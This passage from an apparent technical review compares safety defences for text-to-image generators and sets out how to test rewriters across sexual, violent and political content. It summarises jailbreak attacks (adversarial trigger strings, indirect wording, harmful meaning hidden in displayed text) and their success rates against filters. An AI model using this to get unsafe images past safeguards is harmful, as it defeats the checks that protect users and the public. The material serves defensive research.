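One of their own experiments suggests that this matters. They took 340 attack prompts that had all produced unsafe images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried several ways of choosing the added words:

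| How the added words were chosen | Share still unsafe |
|---|---|
| No search | 73.2% |
| Closeness to safe images only | 73.0% |
| Distance from unsafe images only | 63.8% |
| Both (the DiSCO default) | 63.1% |

Adding words without any search accounted for about 27 percentage points of DiSCO's improvement, and the guided search added another 10. The search clearly helps, but on these figures it accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the search, and not merely the extra words, drives the gains. Generating again from the original prompt with new noise would be a useful further control.

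The safe reference images also seem to contribute very little. Nearly all the guidance comes from the 25 unsafe ones, so they have to represent every kind of harm the operator wants to prevent. A longer search does better but needs more computation. With 32 added tokens and 500 candidate images, 56.5% of the prompts were still unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two unseen prompt sets without changing the reference images. The first, taken from the work on the SneakyPrompt attack, has 181 prompts written by GPT-4. The second has 200 captions that a model produced from real explicit photographs. On the undefended generators, DiSCO reduced average ASR by 47.1% on the first set and 38.2% on the second, in relative terms. On the four defended systems, the reductions were 80.1% and 69.0%. The one near-failure was on Stable Diffusion 3, where ASR on the first set fell only from 8.3% to 7.9%.

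These results show that DiSCO doesn't depend on the wording of the I2P prompts. They still cover only sexual content and use the same nudity detector, so they support generalisation to new prompts but not to new categories.

The supplement adds a fifth attack, APT, which uses a language model to append fluent words that push the picture towards nudity. APT raised the share of unsafe images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 24.5% to 38.5%, and DiSCO reduced it to 12.9%. On seven of the eight systems, the attacked prompts with DiSCO produced a smaller share of unsafe images than the original prompts without it. This is probably DiSCO's best result on attack types, since APT and DiSCO both add words to the end of the prompt.

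### DiSCO's results in other harm categories

The supplement also has results for all seven I2P categories. Zhang and colleagues used the four defended systems and judged the images with Q16, a classifier for harmful images in general. The table averages their results over the four defences.

| Category | Unsafe before DiSCO | Unsafe with DiSCO | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 25% | 9% | 66% |
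| Sexual | 13% | 5% | 64% |
| Harassment | 23% | 10% | 57% |
| Illegal activity | 24% | 11% | 55% |
| Self-harm | 27% | 13% | 52% |
| Shocking | 38% | 19% | 50% |
| Violence | 32% | 18% | 45% |

DiSCO helped in every category, and with every defence, using one set of reference images per system. This is decent evidence that a small, mixed set can cover several kinds of harm. However, the reference images also came from I2P prompts, so the test categories weren't held out. I2P also has no political category.

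The prompts in this test were the originals, with no attack applied. There is some evidence that DiSCO works against ordinary harmful prompts in seven categories, but the evidence for triggers covers only one. These results don't show whether it would stop a trigger meant to produce gore. The comparison with unguided words covered only nudity, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement in the other categories comes from the search.

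### Learned safety prompts in PromptGuard and PromptSafe

A developer who controls the generator can modify the prompt without using words. PromptGuard and PromptSafe insert a "soft prompt" into the text encoder's input, which is a list of numbers that takes the place of a word but doesn't correspond to any real one. Training adjusts only these numbers.

*PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained one soft prompt for each of four categories (sexual, violent, political and disturbing). The researchers collected 789 unsafe prompts, generated an image from each, and used an editing tool to make a safe version that kept the rest of the scene. They then adjusted the soft prompts so that, given an unsafe prompt, the denoiser moved towards the edited image and away from the original. They also trained on 200 benign prompts so that the soft prompts would not change the results of ordinary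 requests.

PromptGuard adds all four soft prompts to the end of every user's prompt. Yuan and colleagues trained them separately because the categories look so different that a single soft prompt would have to satisfy conflicting demands. Separate training also lets a developer add a category later without retraining the existing soft prompts.

They tried this with self-harm prompts, for which the undefended generator produced unsafe images 44.5% of the time. A new soft prompt trained on self-harm reduced the rate to 23.5% on its own. The four original soft prompts did better, reducing it to 14.5% without any self-harm training, and all five together reached 10.33%. The soft prompts are evidently less specialised than their names suggest, although Yuan and colleagues regard self-harm as a form of violence, so the new category overlapped with an old one.

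Yuan and colleagues also compared PromptGuard with POSI, a language model fine-tuned to rewrite the text of unsafe prompts. Averaged over the four original categories, 39.2% of images were unsafe with no defence, 27.9% with POSI and 5.8% with PromptGuard. POSI added nearly five seconds per image, while PromptGuard added almost no time. This is a poor result for text rewriting, but POSI is only one rewriter. T2VShield and VALOR use general-purpose language models with much more detailed instructions.

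PromptSafe changes both the training data and the way the soft prompts work. Jing and colleagues needed no training images, and instead had GPT-4o rewrite unsafe prompts as safe ones. They kept a pair only if the two prompts had similar meanings and the safe one produced a safe picture, which left 572 pairs. Training then brought the denoiser's output for the unsafe prompt, with the soft prompt attached, close to its output for the safe rewrite. PromptSafe therefore uses a text rewriter in training but doesn't need to run one for each user.

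PromptGuard applies its soft prompts at full strength to every request, including harmless ones. PromptSafe has a gate, a small classifier that reads the prompt's CLIP embedding and estimates its toxicity, γ, between 0 and 1. The system then uses:

v′ = γ × v*

Here v* is the learned soft prompt and v′ is what the generator receives. In Jing and colleagues' tests, γ averaged 0.99 for malicious prompts and 0.07 for benign ones, so ordinary users got the soft prompt at about 7% of its strength. When they removed the gate, pictures matched their prompts much less well, and the share of unsafe images also rose. (Anyone rebuilding the gate should check its direction, because the training labels in *PromptSafe* are 0 for toxic prompts and 1 for benign ones, the reverse of what this formula needs.)

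The gate plays a similar role to VALOR's detector, except that its output is graded instead of yes or no. It has the same weakness, because an attack prompt with a γ of 0.1 receives the soft prompt at only a tenth of its strength.

Even without a gate, soft prompts involve a trade-off between safety and how well images match their prompts. For sexual prompts, Jing and colleagues could reduce the share of unsafe images from 66.5% to 1.0% by giving safety more weight during training, but their prompt-matching score fell from 26.33 to 20.34. They preferred intermediate settings for PromptSafe.

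### How SafeGuider removes words

SafeGuider uses the end marker's summary to decide whether a prompt is unsafe and which words to remove. Qi and colleagues built a dataset of 19,860 prompts, made up of 9,275 benign captions, 8,585 prompts with indirect wording and 2,000 with triggers. They used about 80% of it to train a small classifier that reads the end marker's 768 numbers and gives the prompt a safety score between 0 and 1. Prompts that score above 0.5 go straight to the generator.

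If a prompt scores lower, SafeGuider searches for tokens to delete. It first removes each token in turn and measures how much the safety score rises. It then runs a beam search over combinations of deletions to find a version that scores at least 0.8 for safety and has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. For the battlefield prompt, the search would ideally delete the words about wounds and keep those about the battlefield and the dawn.

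The search needs no images, so it takes much less compute than DiSCO's. It also removes the trigger instead of outweighing it. But SafeGuider can only delete, so it will probably work less well when the unsafe meaning is spread across the whole sentence, as in a long metaphor. It may have to remove most of the request, whereas a language model could replace the metaphor with something harmless. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a related defence, PromptSan, which either modifies the tokens that a text classifier flags as risky or adds an optimised safe suffix.

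Qi and colleagues report a maximum ASR of 5.48%, but for SafeGuider this is the share of attack prompts that the classifier failed to flag (1 − d in the earlier formula), not the overall rate u. On the same set of sexual prompts, the complete system removed 83.33% of the nudity that a detector found in the undefended generator's images. About a sixth remained, much of it probably from prompts that SafeGuider had flagged but not fully repaired. Jing and colleagues tested SafeGuider on their own sexual prompts and found that 11.44% of the images were unsafe.

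The classifier wrongly flagged only 0.70% of benign captions from the source used in training and 0.15% from another source, and the flagged prompts still produced a picture after SafeGuider edited them.

### Access, cost and closed systems

The four designs make different demands on whoever installs them.

| | DiSCO | PromptSafe | PromptGuard | SafeGuider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text in, images out | Text encoder's input, and the denoiser for training | Text encoder's input, and the denoiser for training | A text encoder, normally the generator's own |
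| Data for setting up | 25 safe and 25 unsafe images per system | 572 prompt pairs, plus prompts for the gate | 789 unsafe prompts with original and edited images, and 200 benign prompts | 19,860 prompts, about 80% of them for training |
| Categories used in design | I2P's seven, with a nudity detector in the main tests | Sexual, violent, political, disturbing | Sexual, violent, political, disturbing | Sexual, violence, hate, harassment, self-harm, shocking, illegal activity |
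| Added time | 72–140 seconds per treated prompt | Almost none | Almost none | About 6–12 seconds |
| Works on a closed system | Yes, at high cost | No | No | Possibly |

The times come from different hardware, so they are only a rough guide. For SafeGuider, Jing and colleagues report about 6 seconds and Qi and colleagues report about 12.

A closed system here is one that accepts a prompt and returns a picture, with no access to anything in between. Customers can't use PromptSafe or PromptGuard to protect such a system, because they can't insert numbers into its text encoder. The company that owns the generator could still use either.

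DiSCO needs only prompts and images, so it is the clearest candidate of the four. But Zhang and colleagues tested it on openly available generators that they treated as closed, and a commercial service would probably be harder to work with. Customers often can't request rough four-step images, so they would have to pay for 180 finished ones. The service's own filters might also block some of the candidates, leaving DiSCO with no image to score for those. Some providers may object to customers repeatedly submitting variations on an unsafe prompt, whatever the reason.

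Qi and colleagues argue that SafeGuider can also work outside a closed generator by running the prompt through a separate copy of CLIP. This seems feasible, since deleting tokens leaves a shorter prompt that an operator could send as ordinary text. But the approach assumes that CLIP represents the prompt in roughly the same way as the generator's own encoder. That assumption is risky for triggers, because an attacker may have tuned them to a different encoder. When Qi and colleagues moved SafeGuider to Flux, which uses two encoders, they could reuse their classifier for one encoder but had to train a new classifier for the other. An operator may not know which encoder a closed generator uses.

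## Testing across sexual, violent and political content

Any rewriter has to recognise different things in each content category. Sexual content is mostly visible in the picture. Whether violence is acceptable often depends on the picture's purpose, and political harm depends on facts outside the picture, such as who the person is and which rules apply. A good result in one category is therefore weak evidence about the others, and testers need to measure each one separately.

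### What the rewriter has to recognise

*Sexual content.* *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) reproduces an earlier content policy for DALL·E, OpenAI's former image generator. The policy banned nudity, sexual acts, sexual services and anything else meant to arouse. Most of this content is visible and looks fairly similar from one picture to the next. A rewriter can often fix the prompt by clothing the people and keeping the setting, and it seldom needs to identify them. The hard cases are mainly borderline ones, such as classical nudes, medical drawings and clothed but suggestive poses.

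*Violence.* The same policy banned "violent acts and the suffering or humiliation of others". Read literally, that would rule out most war photography and much religious art. Many operators will want to allow some injury in news, history and fiction, so the rewriter has to determine how much injury suits the purpose. But the prompt is its only evidence of that purpose, and users can claim any purpose. A rule about what is visible, such as "no open wounds", is easier to enforce and test, though it will block some legitimate pictures.

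*Political content.* *PC2* (Choi, Seo et al., 2026) argues that political harm comes from the relation between the things in a picture. For example, an ordinary picture of a leader waving a national flag becomes inflammatory if the flag is changed to a terrorist group's. The person's identity also matters much more than it does for sexual content, because a smear of an invented politician harms nobody in particular, while an explicit picture of an invented person is still explicit. A rewriter could make a political picture harmless by replacing the leader with an invented person, but if the policy allowed the original request, this would remove the main thing the user wanted.

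Some political judgements also need up-to-date facts. A picture of two presidents signing a treaty may show a real event or an invented one, and a language model may lack information about events after its training. The rules differ between companies too. The political category in *SafeVision* (2025), which describes an image checker, covers politicians, protests, rallies, flags, slogans and memes. Midjourney's rule, which *SafeVision* cites, covers images made for political campaigns or to influence elections. A picture of a rally always falls under *SafeVision*'s category, but it falls under Midjourney's rule only if someone makes it for one of those purposes.

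### Writing the policy before the test

Test results can depend heavily on which policy defines unsafe content. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied five written policies to the same 62 pairs of images. The share that counted as unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which banned even a kiss. Another policy allowed sexually suggestive pictures but banned the desecration of national symbols. Piao and colleagues also found that image checkers trained on one policy did much worse on policies they hadn't seen.

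An ASR therefore means little unless the tester states the policy behind it. For each category, the policy should say what is forbidden, which similar things are permitted, and what the rewriter should do with a forbidden request. A simple version might look like this:

| Category | Forbidden | Permitted | Acceptable rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Nudity or sexual acts | A couple kissing | Clothe the people and keep the room |
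| Violent | Open wounds | Armed soldiers on a battlefield | Remove the wounds and keep the battlefield |
| Political | A real official in an invented scandal | The same official giving a speech | Use an invented official, or refuse |

*An illustrative policy, not one that any company uses.*

The permitted column matters because a rewriter that strips every soldier and official out of its prompts will score very well on safety while also altering permitted requests. Piao and colleagues made their pairs by editing only the offending part of each unsafe image, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Testers can do the same with prompts by writing a forbidden request and a permitted one that differ in a single detail. The rewriter should change only the forbidden one.

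### What a broad test set contains

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the broader test sets for image generators. The team, which is at Tianjin University and is not the one behind DiSCO, drew up 6 content categories with 14 subcategories after reading the usage policies of seven image services and technology companies. The last column of the table gives the share of prompts that produced an unsafe image on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no defence. The team generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt as unsafe if either image was unsafe.

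| Category | Subcategories | Unsafe with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | Explicit; borderline | 97.6%; 92.3% |
| Violence | Weapons and conflicts; bloody content | 84.6%; 67.6% |
| Disturbing content | Terrifying; other | 85.2%; 78.9% |
| Illegal activities | Drug crimes; illegal trade; theft and robbery; other | 74.1%; 52.6%; 72.7%; 64.1% |
| Copyright | Logos; cartoon characters | 73.7%; 82.6% |
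| Political sensitivity | Political figures; political metaphor | 91.4%; 88.6% |

These high rates are useful because a low ASR with a rewriter means little if the prompts would also fail without one. The team started with 12,251 candidate prompts and removed near-duplicates. They then ran the rest through two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, and dropped the prompts that didn't produce the intended harm. This left 6,432 prompts.

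The rates also depend on the generator. PixArt-α, another open generator, produced explicit images for only 20.8% of the explicit prompts, but unsafe images for 92.8% of the prompts about weapons and conflicts. The team suspects that PixArt-α's developers suppressed pornography in particular. Almost any rewriter would appear to handle sexual content well on this generator, so testers should report the rate without a defence for every category.

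An operator needs to adapt the test set before using it. Its definition of bloody content includes medical images and natural disasters, and its definition of political figures covers any picture of a leader or public official. An operator that permits these things should remove the prompts that ask for them. The set also contains only risky prompts, so testers have to supply permitted ones. The term "political metaphor" could cause confusion too. It refers to content that expresses criticism through symbols in the picture, not to the attack type that hides a request in indirect wording.

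The prompts are probably easier for a rewriter to understand than those of real users. The team had GPT-4o polish them into clear, fluent English. GPT-4o refused to polish the pornographic ones, so the team trained a Llama 3 model to do it. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, averages 86 for these prompts and 2,587 for I2P, whose prompts came from real users. Good results on the polished prompts are evidence that a defence handles plain requests, but little evidence that it handles disguised ones.

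In the team's keyword experiments, a single word identified about 90% of the prompts for bloody content, but identifying those for political figures required a list of every name that appeared. A rewriter could therefore do well on bloody content by learning one word, while a list of politicians goes out of date when new ones are elected. The complete keyword list caught 92.9% of the risky prompts, but this wasn't a held-out test because the team had extracted the words from those same prompts.

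### Leaving one category out

To find out whether a rewriter can handle a category its designers didn't plan for, testers can leave out each category in turn:

1. Label every prompt with all the categories it touches.
2. Pick one category and remove it from everything the designer controls, including instructions, keyword lists, examples and training data.
3. Build and tune the rewriter with the remaining categories, then stop changing it.
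4. Test it on forbidden and permitted prompts from the missing category.
5. Repeat until every category has had a turn.
6. Build the rewriter once more with all the categories included, and test it on new prompts from each.

The last step provides the comparison. Let h be the ASR in a category when the designer left it out, and s the ASR in the same category when the designer included it. Then:

gap = h − s

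Suppose a rewriter lets through 12% of violent attack prompts when its design left out violence (h) and 4% when its design included it (s). The gap of 8 percentage points is roughly what the designer gains by planning for violence. A small gap with a low h suggests that the rewriter generalises well. However, the gap can also be small when both rates are high, because the rewriter handles the category badly either way. Testers should therefore report h and s as well as the gap.

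Step 1 matters because categories overlap. About one in six prompts in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* has more than one label, and bloody content often appears with terrifying content. If a designer removes the violent prompts but keeps bloody ones filed under "disturbing", the rewriter is still exposed to violence. The embeddings of violent and disturbing prompts also overlap, while those of most other categories are fairly separate. A strict test of violence should therefore leave out both categories. Political prompts are easier to separate, so leaving them out is a cleaner test and probably a harder one.

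There is good evidence from a related field that ordinary tests overstate generalisation. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets to train and test classifiers that detect malicious prompts sent to language models. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out each dataset in turn.

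The classifiers had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a prompt's source often revealed its label. A large language model used as a rewriter may well cope better with unfamiliar prompts than these small classifiers did. But a test that takes all its violent prompts from one collection and all its benign ones from another could have the same problem, so each category should draw on several sources.

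The procedure takes fairly little work for a rewriter that follows written instructions. Three categories require four versions of the rewriter, which are made mostly by editing text and removing examples. A learned defence such as PromptSafe has to be retrained for each version.

### How an average hides a failing category

Suppose testers try two rewriters, A and B, on 1,000 attack prompts:

| | Prompts | Unsafe with A | ASR for A | Unsafe with B | ASR for B |
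|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 60 | 10.0% |
| Violent | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | 30 | 10.0% |
| Political | 100 | 60 | 60.0% | 10 | 10.0% |
| All prompts together | 1,000 | 87 | 8.7% | 100 | 10.0% |
| Average of the three rates | | | 22.3% | | 10.0% |
| Worst category | | | 60.0% | | 10.0% |

*Illustrative figures.*

A looks slightly better over all the prompts, even though most political attacks succeed against it. Sexual prompts count six times as much as political ones in the overall figure because the testers collected six times as many. Averaging the three categories' rates weights them equally and makes A's weakness visible, but only the separate rates show that the weakness is in political content. For an attacker who wants political images, the 60% success rate is the one that matters. Testers should publish each category's rate and number of prompts, and report the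 worst rate beside the average.

The Tianjin team found a similar pattern when it tested nine defences that work inside the generator. One of them, SLD, steers the denoiser away from unsafe content. It reduced the average share of unsafe prompts across pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activities from about 83% to 44%. The share fell from 74.2% to 17.9% for violence, but only from 97.6% to 87.4% for pornography. Another defence, TRCE, which retrains parts of the generator, reduced the share to 3.2% for pornography but left it at 40.1% for illegal activities.

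*T2I-RiskyPrompt* also reports results for political content, but the team tested this category separately, with each defence set up for it. Even combined, the two sets of results don't show that any one defence can handle both sexual and political prompts with the same setup.

### Published results on new and uneven categories

Jing and colleagues tested PromptSafe on five categories left out of its training, in one of the few tests of its kind. The table compares that result with those for the four trained categories and includes PromptGuard, which was trained on the same four.

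| Category | No defence | PromptGuard | PromptSafe | Reduction with PromptSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 72.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 97% |
| Violent | 28.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 97% |
| Political | 32.8% | 10.9% | 4.5% | 86% |
| Disturbing | 18.9% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 89% |
| Five new categories together | 14.5% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 86% |

In relative terms, PromptSafe did no better on political content, which it was trained on, than on the five new categories. PromptGuard also did worse on political content than on any other category it was trained on. Training on a category evidently doesn't guarantee a good result in it, and political content seems to be harder than the others for these two defences.

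The result for the new categories is encouraging, but Jing and colleagues give only the combined figure. If the five categories had equal numbers of images, a combined rate of 2.0% could mean 2% in each, or 10% in one and none in the other four. The test also used a single split between trained and new categories, so it doesn't show how PromptSafe would handle political prompts after training without them. An operator with a new rule on political content would want to know that. A full test would also have to exclude the missing category from the training data for PromptSafe's gate, the classifier that sets the strength of the defence, because the gate is trained on its own set of unsafe prompts.

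Differences in failure rates between categories can grow under attack. *Beyond the Safety Tax* tests SafePatch, a trained module that attaches to the generator and corrects its denoising steps instead of rewriting prompts. On plain I2P prompts, the generator with SafePatch still produced unsafe output for 8% of violent prompts and 5% of sexual prompts. Under the Ring-A-Bell attack, the rates were 24% for violence and 6% for nudity.

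| Defence | Violence under attack | Nudity under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 81% |
| SLD | 70% | 82% |
| ESD | 86% | 21% |
| SafeGen | 91% | 24% |
| SafePatch | 24% | 6% |

SafePatch did best in both columns, but its failure rate was four times as high for violence as for nudity, which a test on nudity alone would have missed. The difference is much larger for ESD and SafeGen, so their nudity results alone would give a badly inflated view of how well they work. SafeGen's developers designed it for sexual content, so its result for violence is not surprising. Part of SafePatch's difference may come from the automatic violence classifier, which sometimes flags harmless pictures. SafePatch's training covered both violence and sexual content, so neither result tests it on a new category.

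Commercial systems can have a similar weakness with political content. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-based image services blocked all 240 of their original political prompts, but up to 86% succeeded after alteration. A layered defence reduced this to 11%. Blocking plain political requests is therefore poor evidence that a system will block disguised ones. Testers should run the attack types in every category, not just nudity.

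### One general rewriter or separate instructions

A designer can give the language model one general instruction to remove harmful content, or write separate instructions for sexual, violent and political prompts. The main argument for a general instruction is that it might also work on harms nobody has listed. PromptGuard provides some indirect support, since its four original soft prompts protected against self-harm better than one trained specifically on self-harm. A general rewriter can also handle a prompt that is both violent and political in one pass, without first deciding which category it belongs to.

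DiSCO uses the same reference images for every category, and its results also support a general method, though its effect varied by category. When Zhang and colleagues added it to the ESD defence, the share of unsafe outputs fell by about 65% for sexual prompts and 42% for violent ones.

The argument for separate instructions is strongest for politics, because a rewriter can't infer from general knowledge of harm whether a particular operator allows satire of heads of state. Separate instructions can also list exceptions, such as wounds in a medical diagram, that a general instruction would probably blur. The Tianjin team concluded from its tests that different categories need different defences. SPEED, which edits the generator's response to particular concepts, reduced unsafe political prompts from 91.4% to 20.1%, and pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before. When the team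 set it up for the other categories, pornography remained at 67.0% and disturbing content at 79.9%. The team's conclusion may not apply to rewriters, because SPEED is not one and a language model can follow several kinds of instruction at once.

Some claims that a defence is general mean only that it can be adapted to other kinds of content. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a defence that its developers tested mainly on sexual content. To cover other harms, they added 8,931 pairs of prompts about violence and illegal activities, and replaced the "nudity" direction in their training with others such as blood and politics. The average attack success rate on I2P was then 1.4%, against 2.2% for the best competing method. This shows that the developers could extend the defence with more data, but not that the version for sexual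 content would have worked on violence. I2P also has no political category, so the result doesn't show whether the defence works on political content.

Using separate instructions adds another step that could fail, because the system has to select which one to use. VALOR, for example, has three instructions but applies only one to a prompt with several problems. A designer could avoid this selection by sending every instruction with every prompt, but the input would be longer and the model might mix up the rules.

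A fair comparison would use the same language model, generator, attack prompts and output checks, and change only the instructions:

| Version | Instructions the model receives |
|---|---|
| General | One broad instruction covering all harm |
| Combined | The rules for every category, with every prompt |
| Automatic choice | The rules for the category that a classifier picks |
| Correct choice | The rules for the category that the tester knows is right |

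The last version, correct choice, wouldn't be possible in a real service, but it helps show whether a poor result comes from the classifier or the instructions. If automatic choice does badly and correct choice does well, the problem is the classifier. If both do badly, the designer should rewrite the instructions. For prompts with several labels, correct choice should include the rules for each label. The general version should be about as long as a set of category rules and contain a similar number of examples, because extra detail might improve results regardless of its subject.

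Testers should run all four versions on the categories in the design and on permitted prompts, then repeat the test with one category's rules missing. Only the first three versions apply in the repeat test, because there is no correct choice for the missing category and the classifier will have to pick the wrong rules or none. The designer should decide in advance how much loss of permitted content is acceptable.

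Within that limit, the version with the lowest worst-category ASR is the better choice for an operator whose policy is settled. An operator who expects new kinds of harm should give more weight to the missing-category results. If separate instructions work better on known categories and the general instruction works better on missing ones, the designer could use the separate instructions where they apply and the general one everywhere else, and test that combination as a fifth version.

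## Testing on attack types left out of the design

A rewriter that handles plainly worded requests in every content category may still fail when an attacker puts the same requests in another form. Testers therefore need to leave some attack types, as well as some content categories, out of the design.

### Where the unsafe meaning sits

When testing a rewriter, where a prompt carries its unsafe meaning matters more than how much access the attacker needs, because the rewriter receives only the finished prompt. Researchers often group attacks by access. *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark by Jin, Weng and colleagues for attacks on image generators, separates white-box attacks, which use a model's internals, from black-box attacks, which don't. This grouping helps an operator judge who could carry out an attack.

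| Where the unsafe meaning sits | What a text rewriter receives | What the rewriter has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual strings | Characters or words with no readable meaning | Drop or alter the string |
| Fluent but indirect language | An ordinary-looking sentence | Infer the implied scene and change it |
| Text the image is meant to display | Words that the user wants copied exactly | Decide whether to override the user's wording |
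| An accompanying image | Often only the written part of the request | Examine the image as well |
| Several turns of a conversation | Often only the latest message | Combine the message with earlier ones |

A rewriter that receives only the current message can't handle the last two groups, however good its language model is. It would also need the image or the earlier conversation. An operator whose product accepts neither images nor multi-turn conversations can leave those groups out of the test.

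Some attacks belong to more than one group, for example when a conversation gradually builds a request in indirect language. Testers should label these with every group that applies, as they do with prompts that touch several content categories.

### Why rewriting removes many adversarial triggers

An adversarial trigger usually has no readable meaning for a paraphrase to preserve. A language model that restates the prompt in clear English will therefore often drop the trigger without detecting an attack. Even if the model keeps part of the trigger, changing a few characters may disable it, because its effect depends on the exact tokens.

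The unsafe rate after rewriting, r, depends on how often the trigger survives:

r = k × e + (1 − k) × b

The overall unsafe rate is r = ke + (1 − k)b, where k is the share of rewritten prompts that still contain the trigger, e is the unsafe rate among those prompts, and b is the unsafe rate among the rest. As an illustration, if k = 0.1, e = 0.6 and b = 0.02, then r = 0.06 + 0.018 = 0.078, or 7.8%. If the rewriter copied the trigger half the time, r would be 31%. Testers can estimate k with little compute by searching the rewritten prompts for the original string before they generate any images.

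A rewriter may copy a trigger because it looks like a name, a product code or a foreign word, especially if the instructions stress preserving details. Telling the rewriter to delete everything unfamiliar would lower k but also damage benign prompts that contain real names and codes.

Jin and colleagues tested prompt checkers, which block prompts instead of rewriting them, and found that non-dictionary words also make attacks easier to notice. They used prompts from the MMA attack with and without these words. GPT-4o flagged 99.1% of the originals but only 87.5% of the cleaned copies, so it missed about 14 times as many. Some of those misses may have been harmless, because removing the words could also have weakened the attack.

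In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues ran five attacks against a system in which GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts and a separate classifier checked the images. The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 400 prompts per attack.

| Attack | Main form | Passed both checks | Harmful, as confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Unusual strings | 0.50% | 0.00% |
| MMA | Unusual strings | 4.75% | 4.75% |
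| SneakyPrompt | Replaced words | 7.00% | 6.75% |
| PGJ | Fluent, indirect language | 51.75% | 5.50% |
| DACA | Fluent, indirect language | 57.00% | 8.00% |

The two fluent attacks, DACA and PGJ, passed the checks far more often than the others. However, people confirmed harmful images from only about 14% of the DACA prompts that got through and about 11% of the PGJ prompts. Thoroughly disguising a request can evidently remove much of what the attacker wanted, and the image checker had also already blocked some of the harmful images. Testers therefore have to examine the images, because passing a text check doesn't make an attack successful.

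Ring-A-Bell did worst here, although it usually succeeded against DiSCO on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two tests used different prompts and generators, but a difference this large is probably partly due to the defences. DiSCO leaves the trigger in the prompt, while a language model can spot the string and block the prompt. An attack's strength depends on the defence it faces, so one defence may easily stop attacks that beat another.

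Success against meaningless trigger strings is also poor evidence that a rewriter can handle fluent, indirect requests. The rewriter can drop a trigger without working out what the generator would produce or deciding to change it. It has to do both for an indirect request, because a faithful paraphrase would keep the harmful meaning.

As a control, testers can run the same language model on the same triggers with an instruction that asks only for a clear paraphrase and doesn't mention safety. If paraphrasing alone works as well as the full defence, the safety instructions contributed little to the result on triggers, and testers should expect to learn almost nothing from that result about the other groups.

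### VALOR's results on four attack sets

VALOR rewrites the prompts that its detector flags and then checks the image. It has some of the best published results against attacks. Zhao and colleagues tested it on four attack sets and reported each separately. The table gives the share of images that a classifier judged safe. Of the defences other than VALOR, ESD, which retrains the generator, had the best or joint-best result on every set.

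| Attack set | Stable Diffusion 1.4, no defence | ESD | VALOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 64.1% | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| QF-Attack | 59.2% | 89.2% | 99.3% |
| MMP-Attack | 33.6% | 89.4% | 99.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 57.2% | 89.4% | 100.0% |

VALOR reduced the share of unsafe outputs to at most 0.7%, even for MMP-Attack, which succeeded about two-thirds of the time on the undefended generator. But the attacks all targeted sexual content, so they fill only one row of the grid of categories and attack types. They are also fairly similar. QF-Attack and MMP-Attack add a string to an ordinary prompt, MMA-Diffusion optimises the whole prompt, and SneakyPrompt replaces individual words. None of the four conveys its meaning through displayed text, an accompanying image or earlier turns, and none produces fluent rewordings like those from DACA and PGJ.

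Zhao and colleagues don't split these results by generator. They compare four generators in another test, but only on sexual prompts from I2P with no attack applied. The table shows the safe rates with two of the four language models they tried.

| Generator | No defence | VALOR with Llama 3.2 3B | VALOR with Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.9% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 78.7% | 92.0% | 98.7% |
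| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 72.2% | 94.7% | 95.4% |
| PixArt-α | 93.7% | 98.7% | 96.7% |

VALOR improved the safe rate on every generator, though PixArt-α's rate was already high without it. Surprisingly, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, VALOR did worse on these ordinary prompts than on the attacks. The triggers in the attacks may make them easier for the detector to flag, which would explain some of the difference.

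Zhao and colleagues report two different safe rates for VALOR on the ordinary I2P sexual prompts, 92.7% in their main comparison and 100.0% in an appendix, without explaining the difference. The figures for the undefended generator and the other defences they list are the same in both places. The attack results are also in the appendix, where they may have used a different configuration of VALOR, so an operator should repeat the attack tests before relying on rates close to 100%.

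The results also can't show how much of the improvement came from rewriting, because VALOR's detector, rewriter and image check all contribute to the final safe rate. To separate their effects, testers would need to record which prompts the detector flagged and rerun the attacks with the image check turned off.

### Unsafe meaning in text to be displayed

A request for a poster or a shop sign contains words that the generator should copy exactly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* that the meaning of those words can also change the rest of the picture.

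They first tested this with 60 harmless visual goals, such as adding an object or changing the lighting, each stated only in the text the picture was meant to display. After generation, they masked the lettering and had a vision-language model judge whether the rest of the picture met the goal. With two commercial generators, GPT-Image-2 and Nano-Banana-2, 59 of the 60 goals appeared in at least one of six attempts. The rate for four open generators ranged from 71.7% to 95.0%.

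Li and colleagues then tested whether rewriting would remove unsafe meaning placed in the same position. GPT-5.4 rewrote 120 prompts from each of five collections of direct harmful requests, and 120 prompts with the harmful meaning in displayed text. The displayed-text prompts covered sexual, violent or disturbing, illegal and hateful content, and pictures of celebrities' faces. Two text classifiers judged the prompts, and four open generators produced images from the rewritten versions.

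| | Direct harmful requests | Harmful meaning in displayed text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts flagged as unsafe before rewriting | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Prompts flagged as unsafe after rewriting | 42.7% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe images after rewriting | 34.5% | 52.5% |

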